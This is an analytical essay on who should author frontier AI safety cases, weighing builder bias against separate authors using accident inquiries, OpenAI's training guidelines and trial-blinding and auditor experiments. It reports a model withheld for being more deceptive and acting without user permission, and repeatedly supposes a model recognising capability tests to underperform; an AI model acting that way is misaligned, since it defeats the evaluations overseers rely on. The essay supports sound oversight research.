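Seven of the nine practitioners whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed recommended a stronger safety analysis that involves several stakeholders, including external reviewers. One developer wanted a diverse team, including people who are not software developers, to discuss the case and reach agreement. This advice supports adding people to the process, which a company can do while the builders remain the authors. Experiments in other fields offer better tests of this premise and of premise 1.

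### Attachment and task

The argument for separation often merges two mechanisms. One is that a person who did not build the method is not attached to it. The other is that the person is told to find flaws rather than demonstrate safety.

| | Task: show that the system is safe enough | Task: find reasons why it may not be |
|---|---|---|
| **Method builder** | Attachment and task both favour the system | Attachment favours the system, but the task does not |
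| **Someone else** | No attachment to the method, but the task favours the system | Neither favours the system |

A case written by builders and a report by an outside challenger differ both in who did the work and in whether they were arguing for the system's safety or looking for flaws in that argument, so both factors could explain a difference in results. Separate authorship by itself changes only who does the work, because the new authors are still arguing that the system is safe.

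The example Barrett and colleagues use to support outside review has this problem. An external review of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch, and someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. Leveson's slides describe what appears to be the same review, which she calls a "non-advocate" assessment. It found so many ways to launch a missile inadvertently that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended, and the danger came from cases missing from the software or from obscure timing interactions.

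The reviewers also used a different technique. Leveson promotes System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers unsafe interactions between parts of a system as well as failures of the parts themselves. According to her slides, fault trees, which trace how failures combine to cause an accident, could not have revealed those scenarios. The people, the task and the technique all changed at once. The system's own developers might have found many of the same scenarios if somebody had given them the new technique and told them to look for problems.

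A company can change the builders' task without moving anyone. In a pre-mortem, it asks the builder of the cyber suite to assume that the safety case has failed and to explain the most likely reason. She may be very good at this because she knows which tasks her team rushed. The SCSC group recommends asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?" because "Am I right?" tends to draw answers only from those who agree. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes a company whose engineers added a form of eliminative induction to their usual argument notation, so that they build confidence by identifying reasons for doubt and removing them. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect developers to search vigorously for defeaters as they build the case, and they allow that the developers of the system and of the case "may or may not be the same people".

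But telling a builder to find flaws does not remove the attachment, and she may list the ones she already knows how to answer. The SCSC group treats cognitive biases as unintentional and cites psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people can at best learn to recognise situations where mistakes are likely and try harder when the stakes are high. In the invented case, the builder might readily admit that better tools could raise the score, because that is a routine technical matter, but still dismiss the log entry about the artificial network.

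The benefit unique to separation would then be finding defeaters that builders don't take seriously even when their job is to look for them. This claim is narrower than the one supporters usually make, but a company could test it by giving builders and non-builders the same instructions and comparing the defeaters they find.

### Opposed biases and the courtroom

Barrett and colleagues combine both mechanisms in what they call the dialectical method. The developers argue as strongly as they can that the system is safe, and opponents search the case for gaps and weaknesses. Because the two sides are biased in opposite directions, Barrett and colleagues expect their biases to cancel out or at least correct each other substantially. They compare the developers to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness is not a problem because a prosecutor argues the opposing case. The rounds of challenge and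 revision described earlier put this idea into practice.

The method allows for a biased author, so it is as much an alternative to separate authorship as an argument for it. If opponents reliably correct the author's bias, the builder may as well write the case.

However, opposed biases cancel only if they are equally strong. Suppose a neutral expert would estimate a 70% chance that the model lacks the capability, while the builder says 95% and the challenger says 60%. The midpoint is 77.5%, which is still too high, and a decision-maker who knows that the builder spent months on the question and the challenger two weeks may end up closer to 95%. If neither has considered that the model might recognise the test, both figures may be too high for the same reason, and averaging them won't correct that error.

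Setting a builder against a challenger works better for finding evidence than for weighing it. The builder contributes the 12% result and the challenger contributes the 60% result, so the file is more complete than either would have made it alone, even if their biases are unequal. The balance between their biases matters again when somebody has to decide what the two results mean together.

The SCSC group also considers a legal model, in which a separate case argues that the system is unsafe. It wants the duty holder, the person or organisation legally accountable for the risk, to weigh both sides. For a frontier model that would often be the developer, which has a stake in the outcome, unlike a judge or jury in court. The group thinks it unimportant whether there are two cases or a single one that gives proportionate effort to both sides. That seems too relaxed if one person writes both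 sides, because a builder could make the case against her own suite easy to answer.

The group objects to Leveson's remedy because focusing exclusively on showing a system to be unsafe might replace positive bias with negative bias. A critic whose reputation or fee depends on finding problems has a reason to exaggerate small ones. Every open defeater leaves the claims above it unsupported, so trivial objections can take up a lot of an author's time. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence and on the logic of the argument, how likely they are to hold up, and the effort needed to resolve them.

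A doubt about one step of a safety case could seem minor and still be enough to block a release. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a case with seven components, which they treated as independent and which all had to hold. To have 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If a critic's minor-seeming objection lowers confidence in one component to 95%, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 91%.

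### Premise 4: they understand enough to find defeaters

The separate author doesn't need to know the suite as well as its builder does. A general knowledge of the field is enough for her to ask why the threshold is 50%, or whether anybody tried other tools. She would need more expertise to see that one line in thousands of pages of logs might explain the low score.

Barrett and colleagues meet this premise by requiring their internal challengers to be subject-matter experts. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the people who develop the case to explore every aspect of the system and its assurance. They expect evaluators to understand why the system has the properties claimed for it, follow the overall argument, and look more closely at areas of particular interest, but not to repeat the developers' work. By that standard, a separate author needs more knowledge than a separate reviewer, so an arrangement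 that works for review may not work for authorship.

Leveson argues that no regulator can be an expert in every kind of argument and analysis that a company might submit, and she doubts that she could do the job well herself. She recalls a European regulator who relied on companies' probabilistic risk assessments because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand in detail. When she asked how his staff could tell whether the probabilities were reasonable, he had no answer. A separate author who can't interpret the logs would also be unable to tell whether the 12% score is reasonable.

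An in-house author has an easier task than a regulator because she deals with only one company's methods and can question the builder in person. She may also have skills that the builder lacks. Practitioners interviewed by Cheng and colleagues thought that a convincing, well-structured safety argument takes special skills and considerable experience, and an expert in cyber tests won't necessarily have them. The premise is therefore most plausible for an author who knows the field, has written safety cases before and can ask the builder for help, although she may also pick up some of the builder's assumptions.

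### Premise 5: the gain exceeds the cost

Habli and colleagues mention many anecdotal accounts of people who question whether safety-case work is worth its substantial cost, even without a second team. Leveson concluded that the United States could never hire enough regulatory staff for a safety-case regime. In her 2014 figures, about 100 Norwegian staff oversaw 105 offshore installations, while about 60 American inspectors covered 3,500, or roughly 58 each. Headcount is less of an obstacle for frontier AI, which has only a few developers, but Cheng and colleagues identified the shortage of experienced personnel as one of the main difficulties practitioners face.

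When the possible harm is very large, a small reduction in its probability can justify the expense of a separate author. Suppose she costs the company $200,000 and releasing a dangerous model would cause $500 million in damage. She is worth the money if she lowers the chance of such a release by more than 0.04 percentage points. She can prevent a release only if the case contains a serious flaw that others would miss, she finds it, and the company acts on what she finds.

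The calculation compares a separate author with no extra precaution, which makes the premise too easy to satisfy. The company could spend the same $200,000 on a second challenger, on an outside group with its own tools, or on a month in which the builders only attack their own suite. These alternatives would also avoid the risk that the builders stop feeling responsible for an argument somebody else writes. Supporters of separate authorship have to show that it prevents more dangerous releases than these alternatives would for the same money.

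## The argument for leaving authorship with the builders

A company might have good reason to let the builders write the safety case even if a separate author cost nothing. Writing a case forces people to state what could go wrong, what prevents it and how they know. They notice gaps as they write, and if they also built the system, they can fix them. If someone else writes the case, that person gains the understanding that comes from writing it, and the builders have little reason to read the finished document.

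As author, the builder in the invented cyber case would have to write down why 50% is the right threshold. She might realise that she copied it from an older suite, and spend the next week finding out what a dangerous model would score. A separate author could ask her why she chose 50%, but she might answer in a meeting and use the same threshold in her next suite.

People who hold this view can accept Leveson's criticism that authors look for evidence that confirms their goal. They need only believe that losing the builders' understanding would do more harm than the bias, or that a company can control the bias without changing the author. For the first belief, they usually cite two British accident inquiries. The second rests on methods that make the search for defeaters part of writing the case.

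### Piper Alpha and the company's own assurance

On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The explosion and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in his 1990 report that the gas had most probably leaked after the night shift restarted a pump. The night shift did not know that maintenance workers had removed the pump's safety valve earlier that day.

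Outside checking had not prevented this. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks before, but Cullen considered the inspection too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

Cullen recommended that the operator of each offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator. He saw the case mainly as a way for a company to assure itself that its operations were safe, and only secondarily as a way to show this to the regulator. He also worried that companies would put compliance ahead of wider safety if regulations prescribed solutions. Leveson prefers that kind of regulation, so the two disagree about who should work out how to make operations safe, as well as about the safety case itself.

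Cullen's reasoning explains why the company should produce the case instead of leaving the regulator to decide what is safe, but it doesn't settle which employees should write it. Oil companies often operate platforms that other firms designed, so the people who most need to understand the hazards are the ones running them. A frontier AI developer usually both trains and runs its model. If a separate team inside the developer wrote the case, the company would still be producing its own case.

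Cullen supports authorship by the builders only if knowledge passes poorly between groups inside a company. Piper Alpha is some evidence that it does, since one group of workers knew about the missing valve and another group on the same platform did not. But it is also a reason to have several groups contribute to the case, because a night-shift operator writing alone would not have known about the valve either.

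Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, applies similar reasoning to the people who design a system. He argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that the process should help developers and operators understand why their system is safe, and when it isn't. He warns that a case written only to satisfy a requirement becomes "shelf-ware". He also thinks starting late makes confirmation bias worse, because there is more pressure to show that a finished system is safe. Builders can start writing while the design can still change. A separate author could also start early, but would first need time to learn the system.

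### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of his inquiry, Haddon-Cave concluded that escaped fuel had ignited on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. The design flaws behind the fire had been present for years, and the safety case written between 2001 and 2005 was the best opportunity to find them.

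BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod aircraft's design, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. Its customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

According to the Review, BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30% "unclassified", meaning that it had not rated their risk. The fire hazard from the hot-air duct was both open and unclassified. The Review found that at a 2004 handover meeting, BAE's representatives gave the impression that they had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The project team accepted the work. In the third phase, the team rated the risk from the duct as tolerable, which the Review considered plainly wrong.

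QinetiQ should have caught this. But it never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the handover meeting. It then supported BAE's work without having read any of BAE's reports.

The Review, in a verdict Hawkins quotes, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that XV230 would not have been lost if the safety case's authors had worked with proper skill and care. Haddon-Cave blamed much of the failure on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

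QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE and worked for BAE's customer, so by IEEE's criteria it would probably have scored well on managerial and financial independence from BAE. It had little technical independence, because it could not form its own view of the work without reading the reports. Its endorsement may even have made matters worse by giving the ministry another reason to think that somebody had checked the work.

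The Review also criticised the ministry's habit of outsourcing safety cases to people with little practical knowledge of operating or maintaining the aircraft, while people who had this knowledge contributed too little. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to draw attention to what could go wrong, and making them "home-grown", meaning written by the organisation responsible for the aircraft. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand.

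This strongly supports keeping authorship inside the organisation that bears the risk, but it is weaker support for leaving authorship with the builders. BAE was an outsider to the crews who flew the Nimrod, but it was responsible for the design, so in one respect the builders did write this case. A supporter of separate authors could point out that BAE had a stake in the aircraft's reputation and that the "safe anyway" assumption is close to a textbook example of confirmation bias.

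Other failures would have been damaging no matter who wrote the safety case. The Review described BAE's work as badly planned and rushed, and it criticised the project team for having a relatively junior person manage it without proper supervision. A diligent author, whether in-house or external, would at least have classified the hazards. The Review examined one safety case that went wrong, so it can't show how often outsourced cases go well or whether an in-house case would have identified the danger from the duct.

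Haddon-Cave wanted the people responsible for the aircraft to do the thinking behind the safety case, but he also wanted a body they did not control to check it. His Review recommended an independent airworthiness authority for military aircraft, and the ministry set one up in 2010.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a similar division of work inside an AI company. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for performing tasks well. OpenAI thinks that no frontier run of this kind should continue without structured safety documentation. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans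 to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment, either inside the company or to the public.

Under OpenAI's approach, the senior leaders in charge of a training run answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, this responsibility would count in their performance reviews, to encourage training teams to take the initiative on safety. A separate author would reduce the conflict of interest because the builders would no longer write the safety case. OpenAI's approach keeps the builders in that role and tries to change what their leaders gain or lose. It will work only if the penalty for a weak safety case can compete with the reward for finishing the run. A leader who expects a bad review after an incident also has a reason to describe the incident as minor.

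卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest description of the process. Once the safety case is complete, somebody else searches the argument for flaws and writes a dissent, which includes a separate assessment of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to several senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether its contents are valid.

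The answers to three questions about independence are less definite than this list of safeguards suggests.

卜 does not say who writes the safety case. The leaders are accountable and the training team must answer the dissent, which suggests that the team owns the argument, but a specialist could still draft it. OpenAI has had such specialists. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers the company dismissed, says that Wang co-led the company's safety cases programme.

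The reviewers are senior executives, and at least one of them may also be responsible for the run. IT之家 lists research heads and vice-presidents both among the leaders who answer for a run and among the reviewers who can stop it. If the same person did both, her veto would add little independence. The head of safety and the chief scientist could still stop the run, but they also work for the company that wants the model.

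Somebody has to challenge the case, but that person may belong to the training team. The Chinese phrase that 卜 uses for the dissenter can mean either another member of the team or a member of another team. An English outline by the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, gives the heading as "Dissents (pre-mortems)", which doesn't resolve the ambiguity because a team can carry out a pre-mortem on its own work.

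Even a dissenter from the same team would improve on the Nimrod arrangement in one respect. QinetiQ could support the safety case without reading the reports behind it, but a dissenter who has to write down specific flaws and estimate the risk will find it harder to skip the reports. The training team's response also leaves a record that others can examine. She could still write a perfunctory dissent, especially if her next promotion depends on the leader of the run.

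If any one of three executives can veto a run, one worried executive is enough to stop it, whereas a majority vote would need two. But all three start from the same safety case and the same dissent, so if nobody mentioned that the model may recognise tests, three vetoes may be no better than one. thezvi wants veto points at several levels, including the board and the technical staff, so that they are not all in one layer of management. Unlike another executive, technical staff may know about a problem that never reached the document.

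That benefit depends on whether staff feel able to speak. Korbak and colleagues write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. This is one side's account of the dispute with OpenAI, but such fear matters more when builders write the case than when somebody else does. A separate author may find a problem in the logs that a frightened builder would leave out. If the builder is the author, it may take a determined challenger to find the omission.

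OpenAI has since begun to put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes safety cases as a process the company has introduced, and says a model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, under the oversight of a board committee, but that wording leaves open how often it will. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI also describes the work of its new outside assessors as "complementing our safety cases", which leaves authorship with the company.

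One recent decision shows that a developer can act on bad news from its own staff. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and would go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, according to thezvi's account of press reports. But the head of safety systems explained the results, so the people who found the problems may not have been those who trained the model. The episode is good evidence for internal testing, but it does not show that builders will report flaws in their own methods.

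### Discipline inside the authoring team

Builders who write their own safety case need some protection against their own bias before anyone else challenges it. Because outside reviewers usually come late, Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 to make authors look for reasons against their argument at every step.

For each piece of evidence, the author considers the counterclaim, which is the negation of the claim she wants to support. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether a program's output is correct. The author claims that the oracle is sound because it performed well on the previous version of the system. She can find the flaw in this seemingly strong evidence on her own, by asking whether she would have seen the same performance if the oracle were unsound for the new version. If the requirements have changed even slightly,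 the old results are not evidence about the changed parts. Unless she knows more about the oracle and the requirements, the evidence has no weight.

Under Assurance 2.0, argument steps should also be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the claims below guarantee the claim above. If they only make it plausible, the author has to say what is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that software could add an unsupported side claim, such as "something missing here", to each incomplete step. In the cyber case, the step from the 12% score to the conclusion that the model lacks the capability would have this side claim until the builder showed that her team had drawn out the model's best performance. An author can also write a countercase, a full argument for the opposite of the top claim.

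In the method Hawkins describes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, the author writes the argument one level at a time. She treats each level as a proposal and must look for challenges to it and deal with them before she writes the next. His example is an insulin infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and the first level supports it with a claim about each of three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. At this point the author might ask whether the list is complete. If electric shock is a fourth hazard, she can add it before she spends weeks collecting evidence about the other three.

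Hawkins also separates arguments about risk, which cover what prevents each hazard from causing harm, from arguments about confidence, which cover why the evidence deserves trust, for example because competent people ran the tests. He thinks authors who mix the two produce long, rambling cases in which readers lose sight of the hazards. He links this to Haddon-Cave's complaint about a lack of focus on risk. In the cyber case, an impressive account of how carefully the team built the suite could distract readers from what a dangerous model would do.

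The evidence for both methods consists mainly of reasoning and worked examples. Bloomfield and Rushby call their paper a manifesto, and Hawkins illustrates his method with one simplified pump. The examples make the procedures easy to follow, but they can't show how well real teams would apply them, because the writer of an example already knows which flaw the method should reveal. A builder under pressure to release a model might work through every step and list only harmless challenges. To show that discipline can replace separation, researchers would have to compare disciplined builders with a separate team that examined the same system.

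Another weakness is that the builder answers her own questions. Bloomfield and Rushby's approach makes her consider the counterclaim but can't ensure that she judges it fairly. When she asks how often a dangerous model would score 12%, she might say 5% of the time, because she doesn't believe the model can recognise her test. As in the earlier calculation, a sceptic's higher figure would remove most of the evidence's weight.

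It does make her write the judgement down, which helps anyone who checks the case later. A challenger can find and dispute a figure of 5% more easily than an unstated assumption. So discipline inside the team seems more useful as preparation for independent challenge than as a replacement for it. Hawkins apparently agrees, since his method includes an independent review after the authors have challenged their own work, and allows for more than one review as the case develops.

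A company that combined the two could also collect the missing evidence by recording who found each defeater, when, and how much it mattered, much as Gohar and colleagues propose. If the independent reviewers kept finding serious defeaters that the builders had missed, the company would know that discipline was not enough. If they found few, the result would be harder to interpret, because the builders would already have removed the flaws that were easiest to find. To correct for that, the company could occasionally give reviewers an early draft, before the builders had challenged it, and compare the defeaters each group found.

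## Whether independent judges are less biased: experiments from other fields

Psychologists, medical researchers and economists have run experiments on what makes people judge work more or less fairly. None of the experiments below involved a safety case, but each changed something that a company might change by using separate teams. Different experiments varied whether people thought an argument was their own, whether they knew which result to hope for, who paid them, and whether an objector believed her own objection. The experiments measured bias, so they don't show whether a second team would find flaws that the first one missed.

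### Judging an argument as somebody else's

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports the most direct test of attachment to one's own reasoning. The researchers recruited 237 people online and gave them five short logic problems. Participants chose each answer from five options and explained their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answers. For one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer from their real one, and presented their real answer and explanation as someone else's.

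Later, 53% of the participants said they had noticed, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Of the 108 who remained, 56% rejected their own explanation. They did so more often when their answer was wrong (66%) than when it was right (41%). A second experiment with 174 people gave similar rejection rates of 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

Participants with right answers were more likely to notice, so excluding those who noticed could have distorted these figures, though probably not by much. In the first experiment, about 53% of all participants had solved the switched problem correctly. Reweighting the rejection rates to match that share lowers the overall rejection rate from 56% to about 53%.

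The second experiment also measured how critical people were of their own answers while justifying them. Participants first gave a quick answer, then had to justify it and could change it. Only 23 of 164 changed the answer that the researchers later switched, and participants were no more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. This is evidence against the idea that builders will notice gaps as they write their own safety case, but it is weak because participants spent about ten minutes on the whole experiment for 70 cents. Nobody asked them to find evidence for each step, as a builder would have to do for her 50% threshold.

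The trick changed the apparent author of the explanation, but it also made participants believe that they had given a different answer, so they were judging an argument against their own position. Trouche and colleagues think this matters because people tend to check an argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever wrote it. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites several studies in which people rated everyday arguments more highly when the claims fitted their views. A separate author who already expects the model to be safe might therefore be almost as lenient about the 12% score as the builder of the cyber suite.

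Some participants may also have rejected the explanation out of loyalty to the answer they believed was theirs. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that people with nothing else to go on give their own opinion more weight than other people's. Nobody in the experiments judged the explanation without having an answer of their own, which is roughly the position of a newly appointed author. The experiments are therefore better evidence for showing a safety case to somebody who disagrees with it than for appointing a new author.

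The participants also rejected about two in five of their own explanations for correct answers, so a critic with the same habits would dispute many sound steps. Someone would then have to work out which objections were worth pursuing.

### Knowing which result to hope for

In a clinical trial, an assessor often has to judge whether a patient has improved. If she knows which patients received the new treatment, her hopes for it may influence how she judges borderline cases. Many trials therefore blind assessors to that information.

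*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues, pools 21 trials in which a blinded and an unblinded assessor judged the same yes-or-no outcome in the same patients, 4,391 in total. Any consistent difference between the two assessments must therefore come from the assessors. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average. The effect was measured as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. The unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96).

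The assessors disagreed less than this suggests. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, they typically gave the same verdict on 78% of assessments, and misjudging about 3% of the patients was enough to produce the bias.

An invented trial with 100 patients in each group shows how different verdicts on a few patients can inflate an odds ratio. A blinded assessor judges that 50 treated patients and 40 untreated patients have improved. The odds of improvement are 50 to 50 with the treatment and 40 to 60 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 1.5. An unblinded assessor agrees with him on 97% of the patients but judges the other six, three in each group, in the treatment's favour. She counts 53 treated patients and 37 untreated patients as improved, which raises the odds ratio to about 1.92.

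A company that checks its builders by measuring how often an outsider agrees with them could therefore be falsely reassured. Even if the two agree on all but a few log entries, the builder may have resolved those few in the model's favour, and that is the bias the check needs to detect.

Hróbjartsson's *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* found the same pattern for outcomes on a rating scale. In 16 trials with 2,854 patients, unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 68%, though the interval is very wide (14% to 230%). A more recent search, through 2024, combined 43 trials of both types and found a lower average of 29% (interval 8% to 45%). The exaggeration was larger in industry-funded trials, which may mean that incentives add to the effect of hope.

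### Why a much larger study found no effect

In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) found no such bias on average. Their study, known as MetaBLIND, compared blinded and unblinded trials of similar treatments within each of 142 meta-analyses, covering 1,153 trials in total. For outcomes that required an observer's judgement, the unblinded trials' odds ratio was 1.01 times the blinded trials', with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18. The degree of judgement involved made no clear difference.

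Another comparison between trials, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, also found no effect of blinding the assessors, with a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials.

These null results can be consistent with Hróbjartsson's findings because he compared two assessments of the same patients, while MetaBLIND compared different trials, which can differ in many ways besides blinding. Hróbjartsson warns that trials described as double-blind may also be larger and better run. Such differences can hide a real effect or create a false one. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several of them, including trial size and dropouts, but only one at a time.

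They also had to infer who was blinded, because the trial reports were often vague. They assumed that assessors were blinded in "double-blind" drug trials with a placebo unless the report said otherwise, and they grouped unclear trials with the unblinded ones. Misclassified trials would make the two groups look more alike.

Hróbjartsson's trials may be unusual in the opposite direction, making his 36% too high for an ordinary trial. Using two assessors for the same outcome is extra work, and researchers are more likely to do it if they already suspect that judgements will differ.

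Both studies are consistent with a modest average exaggeration of between 4% and 14%, because Hróbjartsson's interval for yes-or-no outcomes ends at 0.96 and MetaBLIND's begins at 0.86. The average bias could also be close to zero while individual trials are badly wrong, if some assessors favour the new treatment and others favour the old one. Moustgaard and colleagues had too little information to tell whether results varied more among unblinded trials.

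Reviewers of this literature give more weight to comparisons within trials than to comparisons between them. *The impact of blinding on trial results* rates the evidence that unblinded assessors overestimate benefits as moderate-certainty from within-trial comparisons and low-certainty from between-trial comparisons. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies* concludes that unblinded assessors substantially overestimate effects on subjective outcomes. Knowing which result to hope for probably does bias judgement, but the size of the effect in a typical trial is uncertain. Moustgaard and colleagues themselves recommend that trials keep using blinding until others have repeated their study.

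For a safety case, this evidence directly supports hiding information, and only indirectly supports separating people. A separate author still knows that the transcripts come from the company's new model and which result would allow its release. The company can blind the graders, for example by mixing in transcripts from older models, but it cannot hide the desired conclusion from the person who writes the argument.

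### Treating doctors and central reviewers

In many cancer trials, the doctors who run the trial at each hospital also judge from scans whether a patient's tumour has grown. The sponsor may send the same scans to central reviewers, who work elsewhere and don't know which treatment each patient received, so the two groups' judgements can be compared. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* explains that central review is meant to prevent local doctors from biasing the result, especially in open-label trials, where everyone knows which drug each patient got.

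Local doctors and independent central reviewers mostly agree on tumour progression in randomised trials. *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* covers 12 such trials with 4,915 patients. The differences between local and central assessments were small and rarely changed a trial's conclusion, so the review recommends relying on local doctors in most trials of melanoma of the skin and saving central review for more uncertain cases.

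*Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* reports a similar result from a trial of a drug for stomach and oesophageal cancer. Local and central judges disagreed about 8 of 147 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly the disease progressed in the two groups, was 0.39 with the local judges' progression dates and 0.40 with the central judges' dates. This is a weak test of bias because the trial was double-blind, so the local doctors were not supposed to know which patients were getting the drug.

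Central review seems to matter more when a trial has no comparison group. The review *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* reports this overestimate in such trials. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. A likely explanation is that optimism partly cancels out in a randomised trial. A doctor who reads every scan a little too favourably does so in both groups, so the difference between them barely changes. Without a comparison group, her optimism directly raises the measured response rate.

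The invented cyber case resembles a trial without a comparison group, because the builder compares one model's score with a fixed threshold. If she is slightly too strict about what counts as a successful break-in, the score drops and nothing offsets the error. The agreement found in randomised cancer trials is therefore less reassuring about her grading than it first appears. Grading an older model by the same rules would reveal some of this strictness if the company already knew from other evidence what that model could do.

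Central reviewers are also expensive. Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials*, call the process complex and costly, though they work for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, which would save money by doing less of it. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* found central review in 111 of 237 late-stage trials. Those trials were more likely than the others to succeed on their main measure (odds ratio 1.84). One would expect the opposite if central review mainly removed local exaggeration. But sponsors choose which trials get central review, and they may spend the money on the drugs they expect to work.

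### Who appoints and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires some heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the plant and the regulator. On paper the auditors were quite independent. They came from outside firms, had to renew their certification every two years, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

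Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards had largely failed. They sent technicians from independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements. The auditors had reported 7% of the plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the technicians found 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Audits often cost less than the measurements would have, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

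The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. It included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer choose one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old rules reported paying 24,000 on average.
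- Technicians rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. But some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still suspiciously close to the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 14% of the technicians' readings.

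Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit, so the improvement did not come from selecting more honest firms. This is strong evidence that an outsider's incentives can matter more than their status as an outsider.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the 80% each rule produced. The sample was too small to test the rules separately, so treated plants got all of them. The rules also depend on each other. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, plants would prefer to hire lenient auditors, so an auditor would have a reason to be lenient even with rechecks. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

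Duflo and colleagues have some evidence about the effect of the accuracy bonus, because it began a year after the rest of the treatment. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the existing trend when the bonus began. But every treated auditor became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could explain part of the jump.

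An AI company that let its board choose the auditor but changed nothing else could not expect an 80% improvement. Rechecks are easier to copy than they may seem, because a second laboratory could rerun a random fifth of the cyber tests and compare the scores. It could not check whether 50% was the right threshold, which is a judgement that no measurement can settle.

Many of the Gujarat auditors reported numbers that suited their clients, probably without believing them, which is a cruder problem than confirmation bias. The experiment supports the worry about consultants who hope for repeat business, but it offers little support for using a separate in-house author, who would still have the kind of incentive that the new rules removed.

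### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A company can also keep the same author and appoint someone to object. Psychologists have compared appointed critics, or devil's advocates, with people who really disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two others agreed with her that the amount should be low. In some versions, a third person argued for a high amount, either as his real opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written his arguments in advance, so they were identical either way.

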